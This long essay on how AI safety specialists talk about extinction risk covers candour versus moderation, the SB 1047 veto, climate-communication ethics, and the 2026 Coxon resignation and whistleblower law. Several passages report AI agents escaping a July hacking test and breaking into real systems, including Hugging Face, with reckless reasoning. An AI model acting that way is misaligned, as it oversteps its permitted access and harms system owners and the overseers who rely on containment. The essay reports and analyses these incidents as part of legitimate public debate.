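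5. **Who else should be consulted?** She should talk to the developers, to other researchers who could have found the same thing, and to at least one person who depends on the agents and has no stake in the research. She asks for their reasons and gives none of them a veto. To prevent endless delay, she also sets a date by which she will decide.

Most of the people she consults want the instruction kept private until the developers have fixed the fault, and one developer would prefer that she say nothing. She gives the interview and describes what the agents did and how often, but leaves out the instruction.

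## Deciding how much of one's view to state

A specialist who agrees to speak still has to decide how much to say. Suppose a researcher believes there is a one in four chance that AI will cause human extinction within 30 years, mainly because nobody will know how to control systems smarter than people. A state legislative committee invites her to testify for a bill against AI-assisted bioweapons. She supports the bill, though bioweapons are not her main worry. The committee's members may stop listening if she brings up extinction, but if she discusses only bioweapons, they may conclude that these are what AI safety researchers fear most.

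A researcher briefing a committee on AI risk could choose candour, which means saying plainly what she thinks the main danger is and how likely it is. She could instead choose moderation, which means softening that view or leaving part of it out so that the committee keeps listening. People who argue about this choice often confuse the question of which approach persuades better with the question of which is honest.

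### The argument for candour

Soares, MIRI's president, argued for candour in *A case for courage, when speaking of AI danger* (2025), which he posted a few months before his book with Yudkowsky came out. He first argues that people pick up social cues easily, so a specialist who seems embarrassed to mention extinction teaches the listener that the idea is embarrassing. He also thinks the embarrassment is out of date, since Nobel laureates, heads of AI companies and some of the most cited researchers in the field have voiced the same fear.

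He then argues that someone who says everyone may die, and then asks only for an annual report, sounds as if they don't believe the warning or have an unstated aim. Talking about a different problem instead has a similar effect. In *Isn't it smarter to avoid talking about extinction?*, an online supplement to the book, Soares warns that arguments about job losses or deepfakes sound slightly wrong when the speaker considers those issues secondary. Laws against deepfakes also wouldn't stop anyone from building superintelligence, and there may be too little time to lead the public from familiar problems to unfamiliar ones.

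Soares suspects that many specialists mistake their own discomfort with saying something for a sign that it would be received badly. His main example is a dinner in late 2024 with an elected official. He had urged the other guests to speak their minds, but the boldest claim any of them made was that AI might help Iran make nuclear material. The official replied that he had much bigger worries, and that superintelligence might start wiping out humanity in as little as three years.

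The post's main evidence is the praise the book received before publication. Soares says he and Yudkowsky approached about seven national security professionals. Five gave strong endorsements, one gave a qualified endorsement, and one had no time. Nearly everyone they reached through a distant personal connection also reacted well, including Ben Bernanke, a former chairman of the Federal Reserve. Soares concludes that people are ready to hear about the danger from someone who speaks bluntly.

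Soares also reports the less favourable results. Cold emails to celebrities mostly went unanswered, and most people who work in AI declined to comment, as did most elected officials, though some officials praised the book in private. A reader who recommended the post to the forum still found its argument only moderately convincing, because it relied so heavily on how the authors had gathered the endorsements. Nearly all the national security figures Soares quotes are described by a government or military post they have left. They no longer answer to voters or a department, whereas the officials who do mostly kept their praise private. The endorsements are good evidence that serious people outside the field will read the argument and take it seriously, but a witness can't infer from them how a sitting committee will react to one sentence of it.

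A little evidence suggests that recruiting people through milder issues than extinction is harder than it looks. A commenter who had spent about a year at PauseAI used to think that people would join over other issues and come to worry about extinction later. But when the organisation got its material shared in a Facebook group of 80,000 artists opposed to generative AI, nobody took it up, and media campaigns about copyright did little better. This evidence is limited to a few attempts by one small group.

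### What candour asks of a speaker

When readers asked what he meant by courage, Soares gave examples of courageous statements. One was "On my model, this is your most likely cause of death." Another was a company head saying that nobody should be racing to build superintelligence, and that he is doing it only because he expects to do it better than the next person. Soares thought this statement was courageous if true of the speaker, though he considered the conduct somewhat cowardly.

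He disapproved of saying that we can all agree it would be bad if AI helped terrorists make bioweapons. He also disapproved of arguing that even a very small chance of disaster deserves attention because the stakes are so high. He objected only when the speaker privately thinks the danger from superintelligence is pressing or substantial. A biosecurity expert who worries most about terrorists can honestly use the bioweapons sentence. Nobody can judge a speaker's candour from a transcript alone, because it depends on what the speaker believes.

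The argument from small probabilities also has a practical drawback. Another commenter pointed out that people constantly hear it from conspiracy theorists and sellers of miracle cures, among others, and have learned to ignore it. A specialist who thinks the risk is 25% but argues only that even a tiny risk would matter is replacing a strong argument with one that listeners have good reason to distrust.

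Soares was asking people to state their beliefs plainly, not harshly. In a footnote, he accepts that arrogance causes backlash and suggests polite wording. It begins "you don't have to agree with me, Mr. Senator", states the belief, offers to discuss the reasons whenever the senator likes, and proposes working together in the meantime where their interests overlap.

Geoffrey Miller argued that people who believe AI developers are endangering everyone's children should have the courage to call them evil. Boaz Barak, who works on alignment at OpenAI, replied that such talk didn't make him want to engage with the people using it. Specialists can say candidly that a project might kill everyone without calling its staff evil, which is a further claim about the staff's character and one for which most specialists have far less evidence.

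The most useful criticism was of Soares's advice to share concerns "as if they're obvious and sensible", as readers quoted his original wording. Buck Shlegeris, who runs the AI safety nonprofit Redwood Research, agreed that nobody should sound ashamed. But he thought it a mistake to treat a belief as obvious when the audience finds it contentious, because listeners then wonder whether the speaker is an ideologue or thinks they are idiots, and feel unable to ask why anyone would hold the belief. Shlegeris tries to signal which of his claims are easier to accept, presenting "AI is a huge deal" as a smaller step than the idea that an AI might want to take what belongs to us.

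Soares replied that he had never meant for anyone to pretend their views are obvious, and the post now refers to remembering how sensible and widely supported the key points are. He was thinking of specialists so caught up in their own disputes that, when an official asks how bad things look, they waver between 25% and 90% and forget to mention that companies are building something they don't understand, whichever figure is right. Shlegeris doubted that this happens often. A speaker can follow both pieces of advice by being firm about what they believe while admitting that it will sound strange.

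### Whether holding back is lying

Connor Leahy and Gabriel Alfour (2023), who ran the AI company Conjecture, called moderation dishonest in *Lying is Cowardice, not Strategy*, two years before Soares called it cowardly. They wrote that they kept meeting specialists, investors and politicians who thought it would be best if progress towards AGI stopped, but that this was infeasible. These people would therefore support something feasible and keep quiet about the rest so that others would take them seriously, while never stating an outright falsehood.

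Leahy and Alfour replied that hiding a belief in a way that predictably leads people to believe something false is lying, whatever the motive. Their main example was the responsible scaling policy, under which a company commits to stop scaling up its models if its safety measures fall behind. Many specialists praised these policies loudly but mentioned only quietly, if at all, that in a saner world the whole AI race would stop. As a result, Leahy and Alfour said, outsiders kept telling them that most of the field thought there was a safe way to continue and that only a fringe wanted to stop. They added that anyone who feels trapped by the Overton window also helps to set it.

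This last point is their best. If forty people each keep quiet because they think the other thirty-nine disagree, a legislator who consults all forty will misjudge what they believe, even though none of them has said anything untrue. Company staff have further reasons to stay quiet, but the effect on the legislator is the same.

The post is weakest in its choice of whom to accuse. It singled out Paul Christiano, who then led the Alignment Research Center, as "the loudest silence". Christiano answered that he had never hidden his views, and that he often said catastrophe would be less likely if the world could coordinate to build AI later and more slowly, usually adding that this looked costly and politically difficult. His colleague Eric Neyman reported in the comments that a truck had been circling Parliament Square in London playing a video of Christiano giving a 10–20% chance of an AI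 takeover and about a 50% chance of doom overall. Control AI, the group behind the truck, had a director who also worked at Conjecture. The accusation that Christiano hid his estimate is hard to sustain when a colleague of his accuser was running a campaign that broadcast it.

Ryan Greenblatt, another researcher, objected that the post misreported what its targets believed. He said many of them thought well-enforced safety rules could bring the risk below the 10% that Leahy and Alfour considered unacceptable, and doubted that pausing large training runs would help much unless chip production stopped too. People with such views are not hiding a wish to stop everything. A commenter on Soares's post made the related point that someone who puts the risk at 25% can't honestly tell people "this should stop" without saying what kind of stop they mean, because a badly designed halt might make things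 worse. He compared such a call to that of the Iranian leftists who were right that the Shah's regime should end but had not asked what would replace it.

In another reply, a reader on the Effective Altruism Forum argued that someone who wants a minimum wage of $20 an hour can campaign for $15 because it has a better chance of passing, and is dishonest only if they conceal elsewhere that they would prefer $20. The example shows that supporting a second-best policy is not deception, but that the supporter owes the audience a true answer when asked what they would prefer. Despite his objections, Greenblatt agreed with Leahy and Alfour that withholding true statements to stay respectable and gain power is "sketchy".

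### SB 1047 as a test case

California's Senate Bill 1047 looked like a chance to find out which approach works. The legislature passed it in August 2024, and Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it the following month. The bill required developers of the largest models to be able to shut them down, and it also allowed the state's attorney general to sue over serious harm, so Soares understates it when he describes it as more or less a requirement to file annual safety reports. He had advised friends who were drafting the bill to say openly that AI threatens to kill everyone and to regulate accordingly, but the bill didn't mention extinction.

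One of those friends took the veto as proof that Soares had been wrong, reasoning that the bill had been slightly too controversial and a weaker version might have passed. Soares drew the opposite lesson. He pointed to Senator Ted Cruz, who said regulation would put America behind China, and to J.D. Vance, who said it would protect established companies from new competitors. Both men were talking about AI as an ordinary industry, which suggested to Soares that they had never heard the real message.

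Both could read the veto as support because each theory had predicted it. Evidence changes the odds between two theories according to how much more likely it is on one than on the other:

odds after = odds before × P(veto if candour works better) ÷ P(veto if moderation works better)

Suppose the friend starts at 3 to 1 in favour of moderation, Soares starts at 3 to 1 in favour of candour, and both think the veto was 60% likely under either theory. The ratio of those likelihoods is 1, so neither should change their odds. Soares makes the same point less formally. To learn anything, they would need evidence that is much more likely under one theory than the other, such as the fates of two similar bills, only one of which mentioned extinction.

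In the comments, one critic asked who would have switched sides to support a stronger bill, since the companies and investors lobbying against it surely wouldn't have. He also denied that the bill's supporters had been timid, because the ones he knew would happily say it was ridiculous that AI companies faced no constraints on extreme risks. Soares thought even that statement was evasive. If a car is heading for a cliff, he wrote, one doesn't propose a discussion of "gravity risks". But he also recalled telling the drafters that an explicit bill would be less likely to pass and more likely to improve the public conversation. He warned that hindsight might have shaped this memory, but if it is accurate, he and his friend disagreed less about how legislators react than about what the bill was for.

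Newsom's stated objection was that the bill covered only the largest and most expensive models and might give the public a false sense of security. A bill about extinction would probably have covered the same models, so his objection is only weak evidence for either side. In September 2025, after the post appeared, Newsom signed SB 53, a narrower bill by the same senator that mainly makes large developers publish their safety plans and report serious incidents. The friend would have predicted this. The two bills aren't a clean comparison, because Newsom had commissioned an expert report in the meantime, and Soares could fairly answer that publishing plans doesn't stop anyone from building superintelligence. Still, for a speaker who wants to get a modest law passed, California's record is evidence for moderation.

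How much of one's view it is best to state may also have changed over time. A commenter who had worked on a report written mostly in 2023 remembered strong resistance to printing the word "extinction", or even "AGI". He thought blunt language could backfire then but no longer did in 2025. Soares and his critic agreed that it had become easier to be candid. Soares credited part of the change to people who had spoken bluntly in the meantime, while his critic credited it almost entirely to AI getting better.

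### What the ethics of science communication adds

Climate scientists debated the same choice decades earlier. To see how their arguments apply here, suppose the researcher invited to testify has drafted this sentence: "Advanced AI could pose catastrophic risks, and the state should prepare for them."

In a 1989 interview with *Discover* magazine, the climatologist Stephen Schneider said that scientists had to include every doubt and caveat, but that as people who wanted to prevent harm they also needed public attention, which goes to simple and frightening statements. He called this a "double ethical bind" and said each scientist had to find a balance between being effective and being honest. He then added "I hope that means being both", which critics often left out when they quoted him as an advocate of exaggeration. Schneider later advised scientists to keep public statements short and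 to back them with longer articles and books that carry the caveats. The researcher's draft falls short on both effectiveness and honesty, because it is too vague to hold anyone's attention and doesn't say what she thinks. She could tell the committee "I think there is about a one in four chance that this technology kills us all", and attach a written statement explaining how she arrived at the figure and who disagrees.

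Robert Keohane, Melissa Lane and Michael Oppenheimer offered more detailed guidance in *The Ethics of Scientific Communication Under Uncertainty* (2014). Their example was the 2007 report of the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change, which projected that seas would rise by 18 to 59 centimetres by the 2090s. The range left out rapid changes in the flow of the ice sheets because scientists couldn't yet estimate them. The report disclosed this, but a reader who saw only the numbers could take 59 centimetres for the worst case. Keohane and his colleagues proposed five principles: honesty, precision, relevance to the audience, openness about the process, and a statement of how uncertain the conclusions are. They allowed some principles to give way to others, but treated honesty as more than a means to an end.

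The draft sentence is literally true, so it is honest in a narrow sense. But it is imprecise, because "could" covers anything from one in a million to nine in ten. It is also not relevant enough to a committee dividing up a budget, which has to know whether the risk is large or small. And she doesn't state whether the claim rests on experiments, a survey or her own judgement. Giving only the figure "25%" would make the sentence more precise but wouldn't fix the other two problems.

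The philosopher Stephen John has argued against full openness, most directly in *Epistemic Trust and the Ethics of Science Communication* (2018). Many people wrongly believe that good scientists never disagree, guess or let their values affect their choices. If scientists reveal everything about how they reached a conclusion, these people will reject a conclusion they ought to have trusted. On this view the researcher shouldn't tell the committee that her estimate was 15% last spring, or that her office neighbour says 2%. Experiments can measure how much admitting uncertainty reduces trust. But John was defending claims that a scientific community had checked and that outsiders would be right to accept, a condition AI specialists can't easily meet. Nobody has checked a personal probability of extinction in that way, so the committee may be right to trust the researcher's figure less if it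 hears about her neighbour's 2%.

Keynyn Brysse and three colleagues found a different reason for weak wording in *Climate Change Prediction: Erring on the Side of Least Drama?* (2013). They compared past projections with later outcomes and concluded that climate scientists had underestimated several important changes more often than they had exaggerated them. They attributed this to the profession's values. Scientists admire restraint and scepticism and fear looking alarmist more than looking cautious, so they tone down dramatic results without any strategy in mind. The researcher may have written "could pose catastrophic risks" simply because it sounded professional. She can check by asking whether she would use the same words with a colleague.

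This finding applies only partly to AI risk. Brysse and her colleagues could compare predictions with outcomes, which nobody can do for extinction. Many AI safety specialists also entered the field because they were already worried, and they work among people who admire bold forecasts. A university scientist new to the subject probably does lean towards least drama, but someone who has spent ten years at MIRI may well lean towards more dramatic claims.

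### A title without a probability

The title *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* contains a condition but no probability. The book's text narrows the condition, predicting that everyone will die if any group builds superintelligence "using anything remotely like current techniques" and anything like today's understanding of AI.

Some of the book's supporters do not fully accept the claim in its title. Lieutenant General Jack Shanahan, who set up the Pentagon's Joint AI Center, wrote in his endorsement that he was sceptical that the current course would lead to extinction, though he allowed that this might be a failure of imagination. A commenter on Soares's post had pre-ordered the book without believing its title. Harlan Stewart, who works on MIRI's communications, considers the title's claim very probable but not certain. On the podcast *Doom Debates*, in the episode *What Dario Amodei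 Misses In "The Adolescence of Technology"* (Shapira, 2026), he put the chance of disaster at over 90% if somebody built superintelligence with current methods, and at about 75% overall, because humanity might decide not to build it.

Critics outside the field attacked the confidence of such predictions. Mechanize, a company that wants to automate all work, called them unfalsifiable in an essay that a LessWrong user reposted with comments as *Mechanize Work's essay on Unfalsifiable Doom*. If a well-behaved AI is assumed to be one that isn't yet powerful enough to turn on us, nothing we could observe beforehand would count against the theory. Mechanize has an interest in the answer, and its essay opens by noting that critics say its work will destroy the world, but the objection doesn't depend on who makes it. In *The AI doomers are not making an argument. They’re selling a worldview*, the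 journalist Sigal Samuel compared reading the book's story alongside the story that AI is a normal technology to looking at the drawing that can be seen as either a duck or a rabbit, because the same facts seemed to fit both stories.

Yudkowsky and Soares reply that some outcomes are easy to predict even when the path to them isn't. Anyone can predict that an ice cube will melt in a glass of hot water without knowing where each molecule will go. They are much less confident about dates. The heads of AI companies were predicting that AI would surpass human researchers within one to four years. In their online supplement, Yudkowsky and Soares say only that they hope this is wrong and don't know that it is.

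The analogy explains what kind of claim they are making, but it can't show that superintelligence is such a case, because people have watched ice melt countless times and have never observed a superintelligence. The title is still candid, since its authors believe it. Its critics dispute whether the evidence justifies that belief, and a speaker can be candid and still overstate the risk. Because candor requires saying what one believes, a specialist who puts the risk at 25% shouldn't borrow the title as a slogan, however well it works for its authors.

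### Amodei's essay

Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, took nearly the opposite approach in *The Adolescence of Technology* (26 January 2026). He sets three rules for discussing the risks: avoid "doomerism", acknowledge uncertainty, and intervene as surgically as possible. By doomerism he means both the belief that doom is inevitable and a "quasi-religious" way of thinking about AI. He says that in 2023 and 2024 some of the least sensible voices became the loudest and demanded extreme measures without the evidence to justify them, provoking a backlash. Kahn (2026), in *Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei’s 20,000-word essay on how AI ‘will test’ humanity*, recommended the essay more for its remedies than for its warnings.

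In the essay, Amodei says there is a very strong chance that AI smarter than Nobel Prize winners in most fields will arrive within a few years. He writes that a competent official might call it the most serious national security threat in a century. He lists ways a model could come to behave destructively and calls them a real risk, though he doesn't think theory alone shows they are probable. He also says that stronger evidence of imminent, concrete danger would justify much stronger action. Stating what would change his mind is good practice, because readers can check whether he follows through and he can change position later without seeming inconsistent.

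He handles probability less well. Early on he says that nothing in the essay is meant to convey "certainty or even likelihood", but he later says that if we act carefully "our odds are good". Good odds could mean 99% or 70%. In September 2025 he had publicly put the chance of things going "really, really badly" at 25%, and few readers would guess that figure from the phrase. A speaker who admits uncertainty should still say how large the risk might be.

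Stewart's objections in the *Doom Debates* episode were mostly about fairness. He said that people who thought doom was inevitable would not bother to campaign against it, and that the real question is whether the risk is high enough to justify changing course. Amodei calls some critics quasi-religious without naming them, so none of them can answer him. Stewart also thought the tone didn't match the content, since Amodei expects extraordinarily powerful AI within a few years and describes no reliable way to control it. But he welcomed the essay's central message, that AI keeps getting more powerful and could end very badly.

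Semafor's *Anthropic CEO Amodei warns of AI's fast-coming changes* conveyed that message in a few sentences, reporting that Amodei had warned against both doomerism and dismissiveness and considered disaster plausible but not inevitable. Readers of that summary got his position about right, except for how large he thinks the risk is. People who hear only the title of Yudkowsky and Soares's book learn how large they think the risk is, but not the conditions they attach to that claim. Speakers can check for such omissions in advance by asking a friend to sum up a draft in two sentences and seeing what is missing.

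### Telling omission, softening and deception apart

In a follow-up post, *On Lies and Liars*, Alfour defined lying as communicating information that predictably makes people more wrong, about the world or about what the speaker thinks. He included omissions and misdirection, and accepted that one can lie by accident. This definition is useful because it is based on what the listener ends up believing, but it calls both clumsy and cynical speakers liars, which is much of what angered readers of the original post. Checking only whether sentences are literally false misses too much because, as *Firming Up Not-Lying Around Its Edge-Cases Is Less Broadly Useful* points out, people who say only true things still choose which true things to say.

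A workable test for telling the cases apart focuses on the listener, as Alfour does. The test is how a committee member would answer if someone asked, after the hearing, what the witness thinks the biggest danger from AI is and how likely she thinks it is.

- **Omission:** the member says, "She didn't tell us." The researcher might have said that she had come to discuss bioweapons and that her larger worries about AI were outside the bill. The member lacks information but believes nothing false, and knows there is more to ask about.

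- **Softening:** the member has the right idea but too weak a version of it. "She thinks it could be dangerous, maybe a few per cent." This is the likely result of "could pose catastrophic risks". It amounts to understatement, and she can repair it by putting her figure in the written testimony and giving it to anyone who asks.

- **Deception:** the member confidently gives a wrong answer that the witness could have foreseen. "She's mainly worried about terrorists." She can cause this without a single false sentence, by talking only about terrorists when the chair has asked her to list the greatest risks from AI.

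Whether silence misleads people depends on whether they assume the speaker has covered everything. A witness on a bioweapons bill doesn't have to volunteer her views on superintelligence, because nobody will assume that her testimony covers every risk. But if the chair asks her for the greatest risks, everyone will assume that her answer is complete, so she can't offer bioweapons in place of something that worries her more. If she thinks the committee isn't ready for the answer, she can say that she has a larger concern and would rather explain it in writing.

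## Speaking publicly while working at an AI company

A university researcher who tells legislators how likely she thinks extinction is may lose some credibility. An employee of an AI company who does the same may also lose her job, her unvested shares and her access to the systems that worry her. Audiences have reason to listen to her, because she may have seen models that the public hasn't, but also to be suspicious, because her employer sells those models. In September 2026 a number of employees spoke out anyway, most of them within about a day of one another.

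### The Coxon thread

On 8 September, Jacob Coxon announced in seven posts on X that he had resigned from Anthropic. He was 27 and worked on pretraining, the first stage of building a language model, in which it learns from a huge amount of text. He had done the same work at OpenAI. He wrote that neither company was acting responsibly and that both were "gambling with our lives" by racing to build self-improving superintelligence.

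In his third post, he wrote that those building AI sincerely believe it could kill everyone by the end of the decade. He said many executives and senior researchers "couch their phrasing in the press to sound sensible" but had told him in private that they were afraid. He added that his warning was "not a marketing stunt".

*I Agree With Jacob* (paddo, 2026), a post on a personal technology blog, quotes the later posts, which were about the race itself. Coxon thought Anthropic understood the stakes but kept racing because it trusted nobody else to act responsibly. He suggested the remedy might include "a temporary ban on improving model capabilities". Stanciuc points out that Coxon called the companies' safety work inadequate for the pressure it was under, not fake.

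Coxon said he had spent three years at the two companies, but at most a few months of that were at Anthropic. The headline of Fortune's *'Gambling with our lives'* (2026), an Associated Press story, wrongly places all three years there. The figures paddo collected for his time at Anthropic (four months, a start in July, six weeks) conflict, but any of them leaves little time to learn what the company's executives say in private. His claim about them therefore depended heavily on whether longer-serving colleagues would confirm it.

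Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at Anthropic, did so 83 minutes after the third post, according to the times shown in Zeteo's *The AI Apocalypse?* (2026). He wrote that Coxon was correct and that, in his own judgement, the chance of AI killing all humans within the next decade is over 10%. He added that Anthropic was trying its best but "we do not yet have a plan to solve alignment ...". According to *Anthropic insiders warn AI could kill all humans* (VandeHei and Allen, 2026), Samuel Marks, who leads another safety team at Anthropic, wrote that more senior employees are generally more concerned.

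Other employees said less than the headlines suggested. Jason Wolfe of OpenAI called the pace of development "frankly terrifying" but wrote that he didn't know what probability to give literal extinction. Zeteo still listed him among nine experts warning that AI "could kill us all very soon". OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, said only that it was a time for extreme caution.

By 13 September, Coxon's first post had 169 million views. When Jan Leike left OpenAI in May 2024 with a similar complaint, his announcement got 6 million. The Associated Press reported that Coxon's posts had reached more than 100 million people overnight, but X counts views, and one person can account for several. paddo attributes Coxon's larger audience to the colleagues who agreed in public. That probably helped, since Hubinger's reply had 40 million views within two days. But Coxon also wrote after a summer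 in which both companies' models had broken into real computer systems, while no similar news preceded Leike's announcement.

Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, responded within the week with an essay published on 12 September. *We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 2026) says that "over the last few months" he had become convinced that AI's capabilities must improve more slowly, so that work on preventing the risks could keep up. The next day he told CNN, "I agree with Jacob much more than I disagree with him." CBS News' *Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei* (2026) reports an interview from the same day in which he said that "for too long the industry lied" about the risks. But he did not accept Coxon's remedy. His essay said that pacing "does not mean halting model training or technical progress" (quoted in paddo).

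Members of Congress also responded to the thread. The News International's *Anthropic insider’s viral resignation reaches congress* (2026) credits the thread with getting three senators from opposite ends of the AI debate to support the same legislation. Senator Bernie Sanders said he would soon introduce a bill to pause AI development, though he had been drafting it before Coxon resigned.

### Competing readings of the thread

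Many people thought the thread had brought a suppressed belief into the open. Mowshowitz called it a preference cascade. In a preference cascade, once one person safely voices an opinion that others have been hiding, the next person risks less by speaking, and soon many do. The speed of the replies fits this account, as does a post by Anna Wang, who had worked at Google DeepMind before Anthropic and called Coxon's view "a common sentiment amongst my peers".

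The replies are poor evidence of how common the view is, though. Employees who thought Coxon was wrong had little to gain by arguing with such a popular post, and nine people are a tiny share of the industry's staff. The belief was also not much of a secret. Amodei had publicly put the chance of things going very badly at 25% a year earlier. On 28 July, six weeks before the thread, more than 1,100 employees of AI companies had signed "Pacing the Frontier", an open letter asking the US government to support an international effort to develop tools for deliberately pacing automated AI development. Coxon's narrower claim, that senior people choose milder words for the press, is better supported. In *On The Adolescence of Technology*, Mowshowitz, writing as thezvi, had already summed up Amodei's January essay as a warning that AI might kill everyone, combined with advice not to "speak that too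 plainly".

Some critics think the warnings are marketing, and VandeHei and Allen report two versions of this accusation. The first is that calling a product dangerous also implies that it is powerful, which raises the company's value. OpenAI and Anthropic were both preparing to sell shares to the public at the time. The second is that the companies want regulation that they can afford and smaller competitors can't, which is known as regulatory capture. VandeHei and Allen had talked to dozens of people inside the companies over several months and found them "increasingly spooked", but they also told readers that such vague warnings are impossible to check.

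Coxon had said that he was not working with any outside organisation, but on 24 September the news site Pirate Wires alleged, citing unnamed sources, that a public relations firm representing prominent AI safety advocates had booked his interviews. SmokingJoe (2026), in *Former Anthropic researcher Jacob Coxon became a media superstar after going public*, reposted the claim on a conservative forum, and Smith (2026), in *AI 'Whistleblower' Said He Had No Outside Help. Then the Receipts Dropped*, took it up the next day. If the allegation is true, his denial was misleading, which is a good reason to trust him less on other points. It would not support the marketing theory, because advocates who want to halt the companies' work have no reason to help sell it. Skeptics also noticed that the *Wall Street Journal* had published an interview with him 18 minutes before the thread began. The timing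 shows planning, but he could still have meant everything he said.

Cal Newport, a computer scientist, thinks the warnings are sincere but wrong. In *Superintelligence is a Fairy Tale. But Chasing It Can Still Cause Harm*, Newport (2026) argues that nobody knows how to build superintelligence, that enlarging language models won't be enough, and that the idea of AI improving itself is a story futurists have told since the 1960s. He considered whether OpenAI's planned share sale explained its conduct, but conversations with people connected to the AI companies persuaded him that the companies' belief in superintelligence explains more of it. He thinks this belief is itself harmful, and cites the July test of hacking skill during which OpenAI's agents escaped and broke into the AI company Hugging Face. He compares the test to releasing a fleet of experimental self-driving cars onto a motorway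 in the hope that one wins a navigation contest.

The science writer Philip Ball (2026) tries to explain where the belief came from. In *We're all going to die, but not from AI*, he argues that the technology companies cultivated a myth of brilliant men whose creations nobody else can understand, and have come to believe it themselves. He criticizes journalists for assuming that the people making the technology must know best. That criticism is fair, since a pretraining researcher has no special knowledge of how a superintelligence would behave. But showing where a belief came from doesn't show that it is false. Ball also names Nick Bostrom and Stephen Hawking, neither of whom ran an AI company, as earlier sources of the warning. Newport's technical claim bears more directly on whether Coxon is right, and the two sides dispute the facts behind it. Amodei, who can see his company's unreleased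 models, wrote that AI had been advancing drastically faster since about the summer.

In *AI insiders fear extinction. Security experts see a familiar fight* (Hall, 2026), security specialists offered a more modest reading. Artem Dinaburg of the security company Trail of Bits said the incidents so far have generally been security incidents, for which better security practice is an attainable place to start. He declined to predict the future and said alignment looks much harder than his own work. Nidhi Aggarwal of HackerOne, another security company, was less reassuring about the familiar methods, because defenders developed them against human attackers rather than thousands of agents working together without sleep.

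Anthropic's explanation also changed. In July it described three break-ins by its models mainly as operational failures, because it had mistakenly left the test systems connected to the internet. In September, after finding a fourth, it emphasized the models' reckless reasoning more. Dinaburg can be right about this year's incidents and Coxon about later systems. A journalist who presents them as opponents is reporting a disagreement that neither of them expressed.

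### Telling sincerity from marketing

A frightened researcher and a salesman would both say that AI will soon be immensely powerful. As with the SB 1047 veto, both theories predict the evidence equally well, so it can't decide between them.

Statements against the speaker's financial interest are better evidence of what the speaker believes. The marketing theory can explain why Hubinger would say that AI might kill everyone. It is a weaker explanation for his statement that Anthropic has no plan for controlling superintelligence and isn't clearly on track to find one, which investors and regulators would hold against a company about to sell shares. Someone could answer that Anthropic has long presented itself as the responsible AI company and gains from looking honest. That is possible, so Hubinger's post is strong evidence of what he believes but weaker evidence about his employer's motives.

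Actually giving something up is even stronger evidence of sincerity. Coxon said he was leaving the industry, and he reportedly left before any of his Anthropic shares had vested, though he also became famous, which some people would consider fair compensation. Drake Thomas, who works at Anthropic, wrote that he would burn his equity "to the ground" for a 1% better chance that humanity survives. He may well mean it, but he hasn't yet had to act on it, and Zeteo asked whether he and his colleagues would still feel that way once the share sale made them rich.

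Companies can make sacrifices too. *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026), a November essay mostly about legislation, also lists steps that Anthropic was taking voluntarily. In one, an experiment, Anthropic will wait 14 days after training a model that advances the frontier before using it for research on making later models more capable. In *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier* (2026), Häggström finds the offer almost too small to discuss. He had earlier compared Amodei's plan to slowing from 90 km/h to 50 while driving through thick fog near the Grand Canyon, and he now thinks 85 would be more accurate than 50. Häggström supposes, optimistically, that six more generations of models separate the start of runaway self-improvement from dangerous capability. Six waits would total 84 days, and the real delay would be shorter, since researchers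 can keep using the previous model during each wait. Waiting 14 days is some sacrifice in a close race, but a small one for a company whose alignment lead puts the chance of extinction above 10%.

Comparing executives' private and public statements would do the most to settle which theory is right, because the two theories predict opposite things. If the warnings are marketing, executives should sound calmer in internal messages than in public. Coxon claims they sound more frightened in private. Internal messages disclosed in a lawsuit, or testimony under oath, could show which is true.

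Until then, outsiders can compare a speaker's public statements over time. In 2025 Amodei insisted that he appreciated AI's benefits more than self-described optimists do (Fortune, 2025). In January 2026 he warned against "doomerism", and in September he called for slowing down. The change fits what he had also written in January, that stronger evidence of danger would justify much stronger action, because the summer's break-ins were roughly that kind of evidence. He could also have been following the crowd. The change fits less well with his remark that the industry lied for too long, since he has led one of its largest companies throughout.

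The accusation of regulatory capture needs a separate check, because a sincere person can still propose a self-serving law. A month before the thread, Amodei responded to the accusation by saying that Anthropic tries "very hard" to make proposals that slow down the leading companies (Fortune, 2026). Readers can test this claim by asking which companies each proposal would burden. For example, a safety test that applies only to the most expensive models burdens Anthropic and its main rivals, while a licence with the same high fee for every developer would protect them.

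### What staff may say

Sometimes someone other than the speaker chooses the wording that Coxon complained about. The forum post *Safety researchers should take a public stance* (2025) urged company staff to say openly if they would prefer a ban on AGI to the present race. Two practical obstacles came up in the debate about the post. Staff need permission to talk to the press, and the company may edit what they write. Suppose a researcher drafts "I think there is more than a 10% chance that this kills everyone." A communications department might return it as "Advanced AI carries serious risks, and we are working hard to address them." The new version is true, but readers can't tell from it what the researcher thinks or that someone else chose the words.

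Some employees stay quiet in public because they believe they do more good by staying on friendly terms with the people who decide how to train and release models. That can be true of a particular person, but an employee who never uses this influence could make the same argument. It is therefore worth asking anyone who makes it what they have changed so far and what would persuade them to speak.

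Staff who speak without approval usually say they are speaking in a personal capacity, as Wang did. Zeteo mocked her for this because her first sentence named her current and former employers. The disclaimer is still useful because readers learn from it that the company did not approve the statement. Her knowledge is just as relevant with the disclaimer, and her employer can still dismiss her.

Some restrictions used to continue after an employee left. In May 2024 the journalist Kelsey Piper revealed in *Vox* that OpenAI had been asking departing staff to promise never to criticise it. Those who refused risked losing shares they had already earned, and the agreement forbade those who signed from mentioning it. Daniel Kokotajlo, a researcher who had resigned over safety, refused to sign. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, said that he was embarrassed and that the company had never taken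 back anyone's vested shares. OpenAI then released former staff from the promise. Anthropic acknowledged that summer that some of its severance agreements had contained non-disparagement terms, and said it would not enforce them against people who raised safety concerns. Such secret promises also mislead the public, because outsiders take the silence of former staff as a sign that they have no complaints.

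In June 2024, thirteen current and former employees of AI companies published a letter asking for an end to agreements that bar criticism of a company over risks, and for anonymous ways to report those risks. California's SB 53 includes part of what they asked for. Developers of the most advanced models may not punish certain employees for reporting a specific and substantial danger to public safety from a catastrophic risk, or a violation of SB 53. Those employees are protected if they have reasonable cause to believe the report, even if it turns out to be wrong. Large developers must also run an anonymous internal reporting channel and give anyone who uses it monthly updates on their response.

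These protections cover only employees whose job is to assess or manage the risk of serious safety incidents, which probably excludes a pretraining researcher like Coxon. They also apply only to reports made to the state attorney general, a federal authority, or people inside the company with the power to act on them. This part of the law doesn't protect an employee who gives the information to a newspaper or posts it on X, though other laws may.

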